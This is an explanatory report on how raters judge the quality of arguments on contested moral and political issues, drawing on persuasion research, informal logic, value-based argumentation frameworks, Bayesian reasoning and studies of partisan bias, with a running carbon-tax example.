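# Rating the quality of arguments on moral and political issues where experts disagree

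## What raters are asked to judge when they rate an argument

An argument is a conclusion together with the reasons someone offers for it. Rating an argument means judging how good those reasons are, usually by giving a number on a scale or picking the better of two texts. Teachers do this when they mark essays, and researchers do it when they study reasoning, debate and persuasion. The task is hardest on value-laden issues such as abortion, immigration and climate policy, where answers depend on what a person considers good, fair or important as well as on facts. Experts who know the facts well still disagree about these issues, and often about which arguments deserve a serious hearing.

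Researchers need such ratings mainly to find out whether people respond to reasons, and not only to the speaker's charm or reputation. An experimenter gives some people a strong argument for a proposal and others a weak argument for the same proposal, and concludes that people respond to reasons if the strong argument changes more minds. O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, took some comfort from experiments of this design, writing that the better argument does sway people more, at least sometimes. Anyone who wants to know whether an AI system persuades people with good reasons relies on the same inference. The inference works only if someone can first say which arguments are strong without checking whose minds they changed.

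### Validity, soundness, quality and persuasiveness

People use words like "strong" and "valid" for at least four different properties.

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises (the stated reasons) are true. Validity depends only on the argument's form, so a valid argument can have a false premise and a false conclusion, as in "All whales are fish; all fish have gills; so all whales have gills." An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

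Argument quality, a looser notion, is how well the reasons given support the conclusion, by a standard that whoever uses the term has to state. The standard might be whether the reasons are relevant, whether there are enough of them, or whether the argument deals with the obvious objections. Persuasiveness is how much an argument changes the views of people who read or hear it, and one can measure it without judging the argument.

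An argument's quality and its persuasiveness can differ, which is why *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) could compare research on what makes messages effective with theories of how people ought to argue. Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, note that a fallacy succeeds when nobody notices it, so a poor argument can be very persuasive. A careful argument can also fail to persuade a hostile or bored audience.

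The research literature uses terms from logic inconsistently. Seremeta and colleagues use "soundness" to mean the acceptability, relevance and completeness of an argument, which is a definition of quality. Slides on persuasion from the National Cancer Institute (2020) describe people asking whether information is "valid" for assessing the merits of a proposal. Neither use matches the term's meaning in logic. Both are defensible, but a reader who finds a "validity" score in a paper should check what question the raters answered.

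### Why almost every policy argument is invalid

Take a short argument about climate policy, where a carbon tax is a charge on fuels in proportion to the carbon dioxide they release:

> A carbon tax would cut emissions. We owe future people protection from climate damage. So we should adopt the tax.

The first sentence is a factual premise and the second is a value premise. As stated, the argument is invalid. Both premises could be true of a tax that cuts emissions slightly but leaves poor households unable to heat their homes, and a person could accept both and reject that tax without contradicting herself. The argument needs an unstated premise that the costs of the tax do not outweigh its benefits.

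Three added premises would make this argument valid: we should adopt any policy that helps to protect future people if its costs do not outweigh its benefits, the carbon tax's costs do not outweigh its benefits, and lower emissions would mean less climate damage. But adding premises can make nearly any argument valid. An opponent of the tax can fill the gaps in her own argument just as easily. The two sides then have valid arguments for opposite conclusions, and their whole disagreement is about the added premises.

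Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, state without qualification that all informal arguments are formally invalid. In a syllogism, the textbook argument from two premises, quality depends only on form, while in an everyday argument it depends on content. "All" is a little too strong, since a speaker could spell out every step, but hardly anyone who argues about policy does so. A rater who tested for formal validity would therefore fail almost every text, and the scores would not separate good arguments from bad ones. Raters who give a range of "validity" scores to real policy arguments must be judging quality instead.

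Deans-Browne and colleagues took their good arguments from established political debate. They made two kinds of bad argument, either by inserting a statement that contradicted the conclusion or by basing the argument on a public figure's endorsement. They acknowledge that the criterion for calling an informal argument good or bad is unclear.

In the carbon-tax argument, each part gives experts something different to dispute:

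- **The factual premise.** Economists could disagree about how far emissions would fall at a given tax rate, and about how many firms would simply move production abroad.
- **The value premise.** Philosophers could disagree about whether people who do not yet exist have claims on us, and about how those claims weigh against the claims of people who are poor now.
- **The unstated step.** Here both disputes come back together. To say that costs do not outweigh benefits, one must predict the costs and also decide how much present income a given amount of future safety is worth.

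A rater has to fill in the unstated step from her own estimates and values, so two experts who give the three sentences different marks may in effect have rated different arguments.

Asking raters to judge soundness does not avoid this problem. A sound argument must have true premises as well as be valid, and the experts disagree partly about whether the value premise is true. A conclusion that recommends something poses another problem. Blair points out in *Judging Arguments* that a recommendation is sensible or ill-advised rather than true or false, and may call for a different kind of judgment from a factual claim.

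The example is also an ordinary one. It argues for an action by pointing to its good consequences, and *The argumentative structure of some persuasive appeal variations* (2010) cites a survey of 20 public information brochures in which all 20 used arguments from consequences and only six appealed to authority.

### How psychologists make strong and weak messages

Psychologists who study persuasion found a way to obtain strong and weak arguments without settling any of this. The method belongs to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed from the late 1970s. In this theory, "elaboration" means careful thinking about the issue. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes by which a message can change an attitude. On the central route, people are motivated and able to think, and they weigh what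 the message offers. On the peripheral route, they lack motivation or ability and rely on simple cues such as the speaker's expertise. The routes are the two ends of a continuum.

To test the theory, researchers need a pair of messages that careful readers will receive differently. They make them as follows.

1. They write a large number of short arguments for a single proposal.
2. They give these to a pretest group, ask the group to think about them, and have each person list the thoughts that came to mind.
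3. Each thought counts as favourable to the proposal, unfavourable or neutral. Sometimes the participants do the sorting themselves and sometimes independent judges do it.
4. Arguments that drew mostly favourable thoughts go into the strong message. Arguments that drew mostly unfavourable thoughts go into the weak one.
5. The researchers match the two messages in length and check that one is no harder to follow than the other.

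Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, used messages of this kind in a classic experiment. They played 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri a recording that urged the university to make final-year students pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. One version gave eight strong arguments, for instance that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The other gave eight weak ones, for instance that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post. Half the students believed the changes would start the following year, and half believed they would start in ten years, after the students had left. The experimenters also told some students that the report came from a high-school class, and others that it came from a national commission led by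 a Princeton professor.

The quality of the arguments affected the students' attitudes more when the exam threatened the students themselves than when it did not. The expertise of the source made a significant difference only when the exam did not threaten them. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern with magazine advertisements in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, where the peripheral cue was a sports celebrity.

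### The charge of circularity

O'Keefe objects that this procedure defines argument quality by its effects. It counts an argument as strong if careful readers react to it favourably, so the experimenter's finding that strong arguments do better with careful readers follows from the definition. In an earlier textbook, which *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) quotes, O'Keefe compared it to finding that bachelors are unmarried. He also pointed out that if an experiment failed, people would conclude that the arguments had not really been strong or the readers had not really been careful, rather than that good arguments do not persuade careful readers.

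This reasoning is nearly circular. The pretest measures thoughts and the experiment measures attitudes, but according to the model, favourable thoughts are what change a careful reader's attitude.

The messages labelled strong seemed to O'Keefe to contain better arguments, with more relevant evidence, less self-interested sources and more desirable benefits. He thought this was the most plausible explanation for why they persuaded people, but said that nobody had shown it, because nobody had judged the arguments by a standard independent of their effects.

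The 2002 paper supplied such a standard. It sorted Petty and Cacioppo's eighteen exam arguments, nine strong and nine weak, by type. Most were of the type that the Dutch argumentation scholars Schellens and Verhoeven call "advantage," in which A leads to B, B is desirable, and so A is desirable. (The carbon-tax argument also has this form.) Each type comes with critical questions, such as whether something else could explain the result, or whether people really want B. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, answered the questions for every argument. Their answers were damaging for 3% of the questions about the strong arguments and 25% of those about the weak ones. So O'Keefe's impression was right, at least for this one set of texts.

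The second half of the paper builds on *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988), which split argument quality into two components. Argument strength is how probable it is that the proposal would have the claimed consequence, and argument valence is how desirable that consequence is. When Areni and Lutz asked participants to judge Petty and Cacioppo's messages on both, the participants saw a difference only in desirability.

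The 2002 researchers therefore wrote new messages about an oral exam, keeping the promised benefits the same and weakening only the support. In the weak version, for example, grades had risen at a university with the exam, but that university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. Sixty students at Nijmegen each read one of the two versions. The better-supported message was no more persuasive, even when the exam was due at their own university the next year. This null result is weak evidence because there were only fifteen readers per condition. The students' lists of thoughts are better evidence, since only two of the 302 thoughts concerned the planted weaknesses.

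If that pattern holds generally, a thought-listing pretest mostly measures whether people like the promised outcome. This does little harm in the exam case, because students broadly agree that higher starting salaries are good and more anxiety is bad. But disputes over value-laden issues are often about how much an outcome matters.

### The reply, and where it stops working

Researchers who use the contrast have a good answer to the charge of circularity, which is that the contrast is a tool for detecting careful thinking, not a theory of good reasons. Areni's *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion* similarly calls the practice "an expedient methodological tool", though as a criticism. Petty and colleagues argued in 1981 that the difference between the two messages can affect attitudes only if recipients think about the merits of the arguments. A difference in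 persuasion therefore shows that the audience was paying attention, and the lack of one means that it probably was not. This test requires only that careful readers prefer one message, whatever their reasons. The definition also does not guarantee the main result of the 1981 experiment, that personal relevance widens the gap between the messages.

Petty and Cacioppo's own definition of an argument fits this modest reading. They define an argument as any information that bears on a person's "subjective determination of the true merits" of a position, and they expect people to differ in what they find central. They suggest that a cigarette advertisement's picture of riders in mountain scenery may be relevant information about the product for a teenage smoker who cares about looking tough, and that a favourable response to it can count as central-route persuasion. This is coherent as psychology,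 even though nobody would offer the picture as a good reason to smoke.

The reply fails when researchers take the greater effect of strong messages as evidence that good reasons moved people. The pretest supports only the narrower claim that people were moved by the sort of thing that people like them react to favourably on reflection. Petty and Cacioppo also allow that careful thinking can be biased. A person may think hard about a message and mainly produce thoughts that favour what she already believed. O'Keefe, summarising the model, lists prior agreement with a message's position and the quality of its arguments as the two main influences on whether a careful reader's thoughts are favourable. A pretest that counts favourable thoughts therefore measures the combined effect of both.

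The make-up of the pretest group can determine whether an argument is classed as strong or weak. Suppose that 100 people list their thoughts about the carbon-tax argument. Each supporter of the tax writes three favourable thoughts and one unfavourable, and each opponent writes the reverse. With 70 supporters and 30 opponents, the group produces 240 favourable thoughts and 160 unfavourable ones, so the argument is classed as strong. With 30 supporters and 70 opponents, the totals swap, and the same three sentences are classed as weak. Some theories define strength relative to an audience and so accept this result, but a researcher who does the same can no longer say that the audience was persuaded by reasons that are good in any sense beyond appealing to that audience. Pretests in current experiments on political messages face the same difficulty.

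O'Keefe's remedy is an account of quality that researchers can apply before they know whom a message persuades. He thinks this is possible without a complete theory of argument, because people can roughly agree that one argument is better than another while disagreeing about why. He is surely right about the exam messages, since hardly anyone would argue that the story of the successful friend is better than a comparison of test scores at several universities. But raters might also have to compare the carbon-tax argument with an opposing argument that the tax would take money from poor households today to benefit people who will probably be richer than they are. Neither contains an error that a lecturer in argumentation could simply mark as wrong, and a rater who scores one well above the other has probably taken a view on what people today owe to future generations.

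## Why careful raters with different values can reach different ratings

O'Keefe wanted a standard of quality that researchers could apply before they knew whom a message would persuade. Informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in ordinary language, has one. Ralph Johnson and Blair introduced it in their textbook *Logical Self-Defense*, and many later systems adopted it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*. On this standard, a good argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Premises are acceptable if they are true or pass some other test of acceptability, relevant if they give the conclusion any support, and sufficient if they give it enough support to warrant accepting it.

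Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, lists the fallacies that correspond to the criteria: the problematic premise, the irrelevant reason and the hasty conclusion. After thirty years of research and criticism, Blair argued in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that the criteria still have a place in evaluating arguments, though in "much-modified roles".

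None of the criteria mentions persuasion, so they avoid the circularity that O'Keefe found in Petty and Cacioppo's pretest. A rater marking the carbon-tax argument would find relevance the easiest to judge, since even an opponent of the tax can grant that protecting future people counts in its favour. Only someone who thought that future people had no claims on us would deny it. Acceptability and sufficiency are harder to judge, because on a policy question she has to use her own values to apply either one.

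### Which premises are acceptable

A rater can test a factual premise by asking whether it is true. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear whether moral claims can be true or false, and in practice people ask whether they are reasonable. The answer depends on what makes a moral claim reasonable, and two raters with different moral outlooks will have different accounts of that.

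The philosopher Trudy Govier gives more detailed instructions in a widely used textbook, which *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy* (Allen, 2013) examines at length. On her list, a premise is acceptable if it is common knowledge, if people can know it by reasoning alone, or if it has the support of a good argument, appropriate testimony or an appropriate authority. Suppose a rater applies this list to "We owe future people protection from climate damage." The rater cannot call the premise common knowledge if thoughtful people dispute it. A supporting argument would need a value premise of its own, which would have to pass the same test. The rater cannot appeal to authority either, because Govier allows this only when the experts in the field agree, and they disagree on the issues this report covers.

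Govier's list also includes accepting a premise provisionally, for the sake of argument, and then treating the conclusion as provisional too. A rater who did this could judge how well the premises support the conclusion without endorsing the premises, but this is a different task from judging the argument as a whole.

Raters can also disagree about whether an argument is circular. Govier rejects an argument if nobody could rationally accept one of its premises without already accepting its conclusion. One rater may reject the premise of "A fetus has the same right to life as an adult, so abortion is wrong," suspect that people believe it only because they oppose abortion, and mark the argument down for begging the question. Another rater may have come to the premise through a religious or philosophical view of what a person is, and she will see it as an ordinary reason for the conclusion.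 Allen notes in a footnote that if someone has an independent reason to believe a premise, her acceptance of it does not depend on the conclusion.

### How much support is enough

A rater's values affect whether she judges an argument's support sufficient, because they influence how much evidence she demands and how much weight she gives to different reasons.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that a scientist needs stronger evidence to accept a hypothesis when a mistake would be worse. No scientific hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. For example, people want to be very sure before they accept that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, because an error would kill patients.

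The same reasoning applies to policy. Suppose two raters read an argument and agree that the carbon tax has a 60% chance of doing more good than harm. One of them thinks that wrongly adopting the tax would be three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. To minimise the expected harm from mistakes, she should want a probability above 75% before adopting the tax. The other thinks that wrongly rejecting it would be three times as bad, so anything above 25% is enough for him. She will call the argument's support insufficient and he will call it sufficient, although they agree about what the evidence shows.

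The raters could avoid this disagreement by reporting the 60% and leaving the threshold to someone else. But "more good than harm," like the unstated step in the carbon-tax argument, depends on how each rater compares goods and harms.

Such comparisons are common in real arguments. Philosophers call an argument conductive if it gives separate reasons that each count towards a conclusion without proving it, sometimes while admitting reasons against it. In *Appeals to Considerations*, Hitchcock (2013) reports on two small samples of arguments that he had sorted by type. Arguments that apply criteria or weigh pros and cons made up 28% of the sample from books in a university library and 49% of the sample from calls to radio talk shows. Govier holds in *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument* that such reasoning is hard to capture in general rules, because it depends on how much each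 factor counts "in the balance". Thomas Fischer treats the weight of reasons as a major part of what sufficiency means.

Suppose two raters agree that a tax would spare future people 100 units of hardship and impose 60 units on poor households today. A rater who weights everyone equally sees a net gain of 40, while one who gives future hardship half weight counts the benefit as 50 and sees a net loss of 10. More information about the tax would not settle this disagreement, since neither rater has a fact wrong. ICAR's encyclopedia entry *Conductive Argument* similarly says that conductive reasoning is typically concerned with moral or aesthetic values and "does not depend on information as such".

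Not every such judgment is a matter of taste. Hitchcock points out that weighing is only one way to judge a conductive argument, and that the conclusion of such an argument sometimes follows conclusively. If a tax would cost the poor nothing and cut emissions, the two raters would reach the same verdict whatever positive weights they gave the two effects. Their weights matter only when there are real considerations on both sides, as there usually are on issues that stay controversial.

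### Whether quality depends on the audience

A philosopher can accept all of this and still hold that quality is a property of the argument alone. On one such view, a good argument must have true premises, regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Govier disagrees, calling a premise acceptable when it would be reasonable for the argument's audience to accept it. When you appraise an argument, she says, you are that audience. Allen thinks a theory could keep both ideas. An argument would be good only if its premises were true, and good relative to an audience only if that audience had adequate grounds for believing them. A doctor who recommended a treatment based on careful trials that later turned out to be wrong would have given an argument that was good only relative to its audience.

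Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca gave the audience a much larger role in *The New Rhetoric*. Perelman held that people can disagree about a decision without either side making an error of logic or calculation. They may differ about which rule applies, which ends to consider and what their values mean. He drew many of his examples from law, where both sides may present sound arguments and the judge must still choose between them, guided by the values that the law exists to protect.

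Raters can report only their own judgments about whether we owe future people protection, so their marks will differ just as much whether or not there is a fact about it. Whether there is such a fact does affect how a researcher should interpret the difference. If moral premises are true or false, then at least one of two raters who give opposite verdicts on a premise is mistaken, though nobody can tell which from the marks. On Perelman's view, it is possible that neither is mistaken.

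### A formal model of audiences and values

The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon built a formal model of Perelman's idea in his 2003 paper *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*. He started from Phan Minh Dung's model, which represents a dispute as a diagram in which points stand for arguments and arrows show which arguments attack which. In Dung's model, every attack succeeds unless another argument defeats the attacker. Bench-Capon thought this suited disputes about facts better than disputes about what to do. For example, some people want higher taxes for the sake of equality, and others want lower taxes for the sake of enterprise. Both groups may agree about the effects of each policy and value both equality and enterprise, but still disagree about taxes because they differ on how much each value matters.

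A value-based argumentation framework therefore has five parts:

- a finite set of arguments;
- a list of which arguments attack which;
- a set of values;
- an assignment of one value to each argument, namely the value that accepting the argument would promote or defend;
- a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values.

An attack on an argument succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the value promoted by the attacked argument above the value promoted by the attacker. It therefore succeeds when both arguments promote the same value or the audience has no preference between their values. Bench-Capon calls a successful attack a defeat.

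Each audience then keeps a set of arguments in which none successfully attacks another. If an argument outside the set defeats a member, some member must defeat that argument in return, and adding any other argument to the set would break these rules. Bench-Capon proves that a full ranking of the values gives exactly one such set, provided that no arguments with the same value attack one another in a circle.

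In the carbon-tax dispute, let A be the argument that we should adopt the tax because it protects future people, and B the argument that we should reject it because it burdens poor households. They recommend opposite actions, so each attacks the other. An audience that ranks protecting future people higher keeps A, since B's attack fails, while one that ranks relief for the poor higher keeps B. For an audience with no ranking, both attacks succeed, and it can defend either argument. *Value-based Argumentation*, Bench-Capon's later survey with Katie Atkinson, points out that a standard framework permits either choice in such a dilemma and gives no reason to prefer one.

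People who rank values in opposite orders can still agree about a particular argument. Bench-Capon illustrates this with a case from legal philosophy. Hal, who has diabetes, loses his insulin by accident and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out. His defence is that a person may use someone else's property to save their own life. The objection is that he infringed Carla's property rights, and the reply is that her rights are intact if he compensates her. People who rank life above property accept Hal's defence because the objection cannot defeat it. People who rank property above life also accept it, because the reply appeals to property too and so defeats the objection. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if only some do.

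### Adding facts to the carbon-tax case

Facts can produce the same kind of agreement. Bench-Capon treats truth as a value that every audience must rank first, because he thinks a person who puts what she wants above the facts has given up rational argument for wishful thinking.

C is the factual claim that the government returns the revenue from the tax in equal payments to everyone, and that these payments leave most poor households better off. C attacks B. Everyone ranks truth first, so C defeats B for every audience, and nothing then defeats A. Every audience now accepts A and C, including the one that ranks the poor above future people. Its members still rank the two values the same way, but they have learned that the values do not conflict on this question.

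But suppose someone disputes C. Let D be the claim that the payments do not leave most poor households better off, perhaps because many of them live in draughty houses and drive long distances. C and D attack each other, and since both are factual claims, no ranking of values can decide between them. The verdict now depends on belief as well as on values:

| Value the audience ranks higher | Factual claim it believes | Arguments it keeps |
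|---|---|---|
| Protection of future people | C: most poor households gain | A and C |
| Protection of future people | D: most poor households do not gain | A and D |
| Relief for the poor | C: most poor households gain | A and C |
| Relief for the poor | D: most poor households do not gain | B and D |

The only people who reject the tax are those who both rank the poor first and believe D. They may seem to care too little about the future, but their values would lead them to support the tax if they believed C. Bench-Capon concludes that anyone who wants to persuade a determined opponent should settle the facts first, since otherwise the opponent can choose whichever factual claim suits her.

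The model is useful mainly because it separates these two sources of disagreement, but it is a crude model of how people rate arguments. An audience that ranks future people first keeps A however small the cut in emissions and however heavy the burden on the poor, whereas a sensible rater would want to know both amounts. Each argument can promote only one value, though *Preference-based argumentation* generalises the model to arguments that promote several. Bench-Capon also assumes that everyone accepts all the values as good and differs only in how they rank them, so the model doesn't cover someone who denies that future people have any claims.

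A less obvious assumption is that the disputants agree about which arguments attack which. Even if C is true and the payments help *most* poor households, some still lose. A rater who objects to imposing losses on any poor household can therefore believe C but deny that it answers B. The raters would then disagree about whether C is a good reply before they had ranked any values.

### What prior beliefs do to ratings

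When C and D are in dispute, raters who share all their values can still disagree. Psychologists often analyse such cases with Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford used it as a general account of everyday argument, in which the reasons are evidence and the conclusion is a hypothesis. One form of the theorem is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

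The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. It measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim.

Even a perfectly rational person who is unsure whether to trust a source will judge its reliability by comparing what it reports with what she already believed. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, cites formal work by Koehler (1993) on this point. Williams compares this to how scientists should be more sceptical of a study that claims to undermine a well-established result.

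Suppose an economist asserts C. Two raters each think there is a 0.5 probability that she is reliable. If she is reliable, she reports the truth. If she is unreliable, she asserts C half the time, whether or not C is true. Before hearing from her, the first rater gave C a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.1.

1. If C is true, the probability that she asserts it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
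2. If C is false, only an unreliable economist would assert it, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
3. The likelihood ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 for both raters.
4. The first rater expected to hear the claim with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. The part of this that comes from a reliable economist is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. She now puts the economist's reliability at 0.45 ÷ 0.70, or 0.64.
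5. The second rater expected to hear the claim with probability 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30, of which 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 comes from a reliable economist. He puts her reliability at 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or 0.17.

Neither rater has made a mistake, and whether they appear to disagree depends on what a researcher asks them:

| Question | Rater with prior 0.9 | Rater with prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that the source is reliable? | 0.64 | 0.17 |
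| How likely is the claim now? | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| How far did your probability rise? | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| How many times likelier is this report if the claim is true? | 3 | 3 |

Even raters who reason perfectly can therefore show an agreement effect, meaning that those who already accept the conclusion rate the argument higher. The effect appears if the researcher asks about the source or the conclusion, but not if she asks about the likelihood ratio. If she measures how much raters changed their views, the sceptics show the larger change. On many scales, raters judge only how strong or convincing an argument is, which they could sensibly take to mean any of these things.

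The raters agreed on the likelihood ratio only because they started with the same trust in the economist. If the probability that she is reliable is *r*, the ratio is (1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*). Suppose she then makes a claim about an unrelated matter. The first rater, who now trusts her more than before, should give this claim a likelihood ratio of 4.6, and the second should give it 1.4. Because they disagreed about carbon payments, they now disagree about how strong her evidence is on every other topic, including those on which they had agreed.

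### Differences that Bayes' theorem does not excuse

Some gaps between supporters' and opponents' ratings are not rational, and the same arithmetic helps to identify them.

One mistake is to use the prior belief twice. The second rater was right to lower his estimate of the economist's reliability to 0.17. Suppose he then decided that such a dubious source deserved little attention, and used a likelihood ratio of 1.4 for the claim she had just made. He would reach a probability of 0.13 for C instead of the correct 0.25. His doubt about C had already lowered his trust in her, and he would then be using that lower trust as a reason to discount her claim.

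The mistake matters more when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a second economist, whom both raters initially trusted as much as the first, asserts that C is false. If the raters handle the two reports correctly, the reports cancel out and the raters return to 0.9 and 0.1. If each rater instead discounts the unwelcome report and inflates the welcome one in this way, judging both by their original view, the raters end up further apart than they began, at 0.97 and 0.03.

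However, raters can move further apart without making an error. Williams cites Benoît and Dubra, who showed that people who care only about accuracy can become more polarised after seeing the same mixed evidence, under conditions that polarisation experiments do not rule out. A researcher has to know how the raters understood the evidence before calling the result irrational.

Prior beliefs also shouldn't affect a rater's judgment of whether an argument is logically valid. Yet people more readily call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, even if they have no stake in it, as with "Roses are living things." This error is called belief bias. A rater can properly doubt a study because its result surprises her, but she makes a mistake if her surprise leads her to misread the numbers in its table.

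The account also may not cover moral claims. It needs a probability for each claim, and it is unclear what it would mean to give "We owe future people protection" a probability of 0.7. If moral claims are true or false, a person can be more or less confident in one. But she would still need to say what evidence would be more likely if it were true than if it were false, and it is hard to think of an observation about obligations that works like the economist's report. If moral claims express commitments rather than beliefs, they have no probabilities. Decision theory would then represent them as the utilities people attach to outcomes, and Bayes' theorem can't determine whose utilities are right.

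*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) proposes a reading that avoids this problem. When a person calls one health policy better than another, she may mean that it is more likely to realise the values she finds important. That is a prediction, so it can have a probability. But on this reading, a socialist and a libertarian who assess "This policy is better" are assessing different predictions, so their likelihood ratios for the same piece of evidence could differ and both be correct. The fourth question in the table would then no longer lead them to agree.

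The Bayesian account therefore works well for C and D but badly for the premise about what we owe future people. A single rating of the whole carbon-tax argument covers both a part that raters with different priors can reasonably mark differently and a part where their disagreement may not be about priors.

### Motive or sincere belief

The raters described so far are trying to get the answer right. But many political scientists think that loyalty to a party often gives people goals other than accuracy, and that these goals unconsciously distort how they judge evidence. Williams calls this view the Partisan Bias Hypothesis.

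The usual experiment gives people two pieces of information that match except in which side they favour. People tend to judge the congenial one more kindly, for instance by rating a study's methods as better. Williams explains that critics doubt this shows motivated reasoning because a partisan usually already believes the conclusion she wants to reach, so changing which side the information favours also changes how well it fits her beliefs. An honest Bayesian who was unsure of the source would rate the congenial study higher too. Keith Stanovich has replied that the prior beliefs themselves may come from motivated reasoning. Williams answers that this could be true, but that the experiments cannot show it because they don't measure how people formed their beliefs.

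*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* defends partisans more directly. People who want accurate beliefs ask whether a source knows the subject and means them well. A fellow partisan shares their values, so she tends to be right, by their standards, about which policies are better. She also has less reason to mislead them, particularly on polarised topics, where opponents have the most to gain from manipulation. The paper concludes that trusting fellow partisans becomes easier to justify as a topic becomes more polarised.

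The defence assumes that people choose a party because it shares their values. The paper discusses Woodard's objection that people often take their values from their party instead. In Levendusky's data on people whose party and position on an issue no longer matched, people changed their position to fit their party in 53% of cases and changed party to fit their position in 28%. If people adopt their party's views, they cannot use their agreement with those views as independent evidence that the party is trustworthy.

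Williams concedes the critics' point about the standard experiments but defends the idea of motivated reasoning on other grounds. He thinks that supporting a party makes people act something like its press secretaries, who select and frame facts to justify the party's claim to power rather than simply inventing them. This would explain why partisans respond to clear evidence but still side with their party. In one study, Democrats and Republicans agreed on the number of American casualties in Iraq but disagreed about whether it was high or low. In other research, voters who all admitted that the economy was doing badly disagreed about whom to blame.

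The Iraq result is weaker evidence than it looks. Whether a person considers a number of deaths high depends partly on what they think the war was worth, so the two groups may have been sincerely expressing different values. The experiments on advocacy are more convincing. People randomly assigned to argue for a position in which they have no stake shift their beliefs towards it, and because the assignment is random, their prior beliefs cannot explain the shift.

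Even so, the people in these experiments had taken on the job of arguing a case. Someone who rates anonymous arguments for a small payment has no such job, so her bias may be weaker. An expert who has campaigned on the issue for years is much more like the people in the experiments. The defence based on trust is also limited. It explains why people favour messages from their own side, but it does little to explain how they rate unsigned arguments, which they can judge only by content.

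Researchers need different remedies for the two explanations. If raters differ because of sincere prior beliefs, a better question may remove much of the difference, as the question about the likelihood ratio did in the economist case, but raters who want their side to win can slant their answers to that question too. Williams mentions several ways to tell the explanations apart, such as choosing topics on which people have no prior beliefs, measuring prior beliefs to rule out their influence, or changing people's motives directly. He regards recent experiments by Thaler (2022) that try to do this as compelling evidence that some motivated reasoning exists, though he doubts that any experiment can conclusively rule out an explanation based on belief.

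## Experiments on how people's own views affect their ratings

Psychologists measured the agreement effect long before the dispute over whether it comes from motives or honest beliefs. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 undergraduates, half for capital punishment and half against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The experimenters varied which research method was paired with which result, so that neither result had better methods behind it overall. Students on both sides rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing. They also reported that the reading had made their views more extreme.

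Later researchers have not always found that last result. In an experiment on social and political topics, Coulson and co-authors found that participants' ratings of arguments followed their prior beliefs, but their views did not polarise afterwards. People can therefore favour their own side when rating arguments and still learn something from the other side.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) had students rate arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action, and told them to put their feelings aside. The students still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. The effect was largest among those who had strong views or knew a lot about politics.

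In both experiments, a student could have had honest grounds for doubting the unwelcome material. There are no such grounds for misjudging whether a syllogism is valid, because validity depends only on form. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) found that people accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 10% when it was not.

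In *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) did the same with political conclusions. Such a syllogism might be: "Governments should reject every policy that harms poor households. A carbon tax harms poor households. Therefore, governments should reject a carbon tax." This argument is valid whatever one thinks of the tax. The samples included 924 visitors to the research website YourMorals.org and a nationally representative group of 1,109 Americans. Liberals were better at spotting flawed arguments for conservative conclusions, and conservatives were better at spotting those for liberal conclusions.

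These were plain mistakes. But hardly any real policy arguments are syllogisms, so the experiments do not show how people rate an argument's quality in the looser sense.

### Short arguments about real political claims

Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann studied how people's own views affect their ratings of arguments in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (*Cognition*, 2025). Participants first rated how true they thought eight political claims were, on a seven-point scale. They then read one argument for or against each claim and rated its quality on a six-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good".

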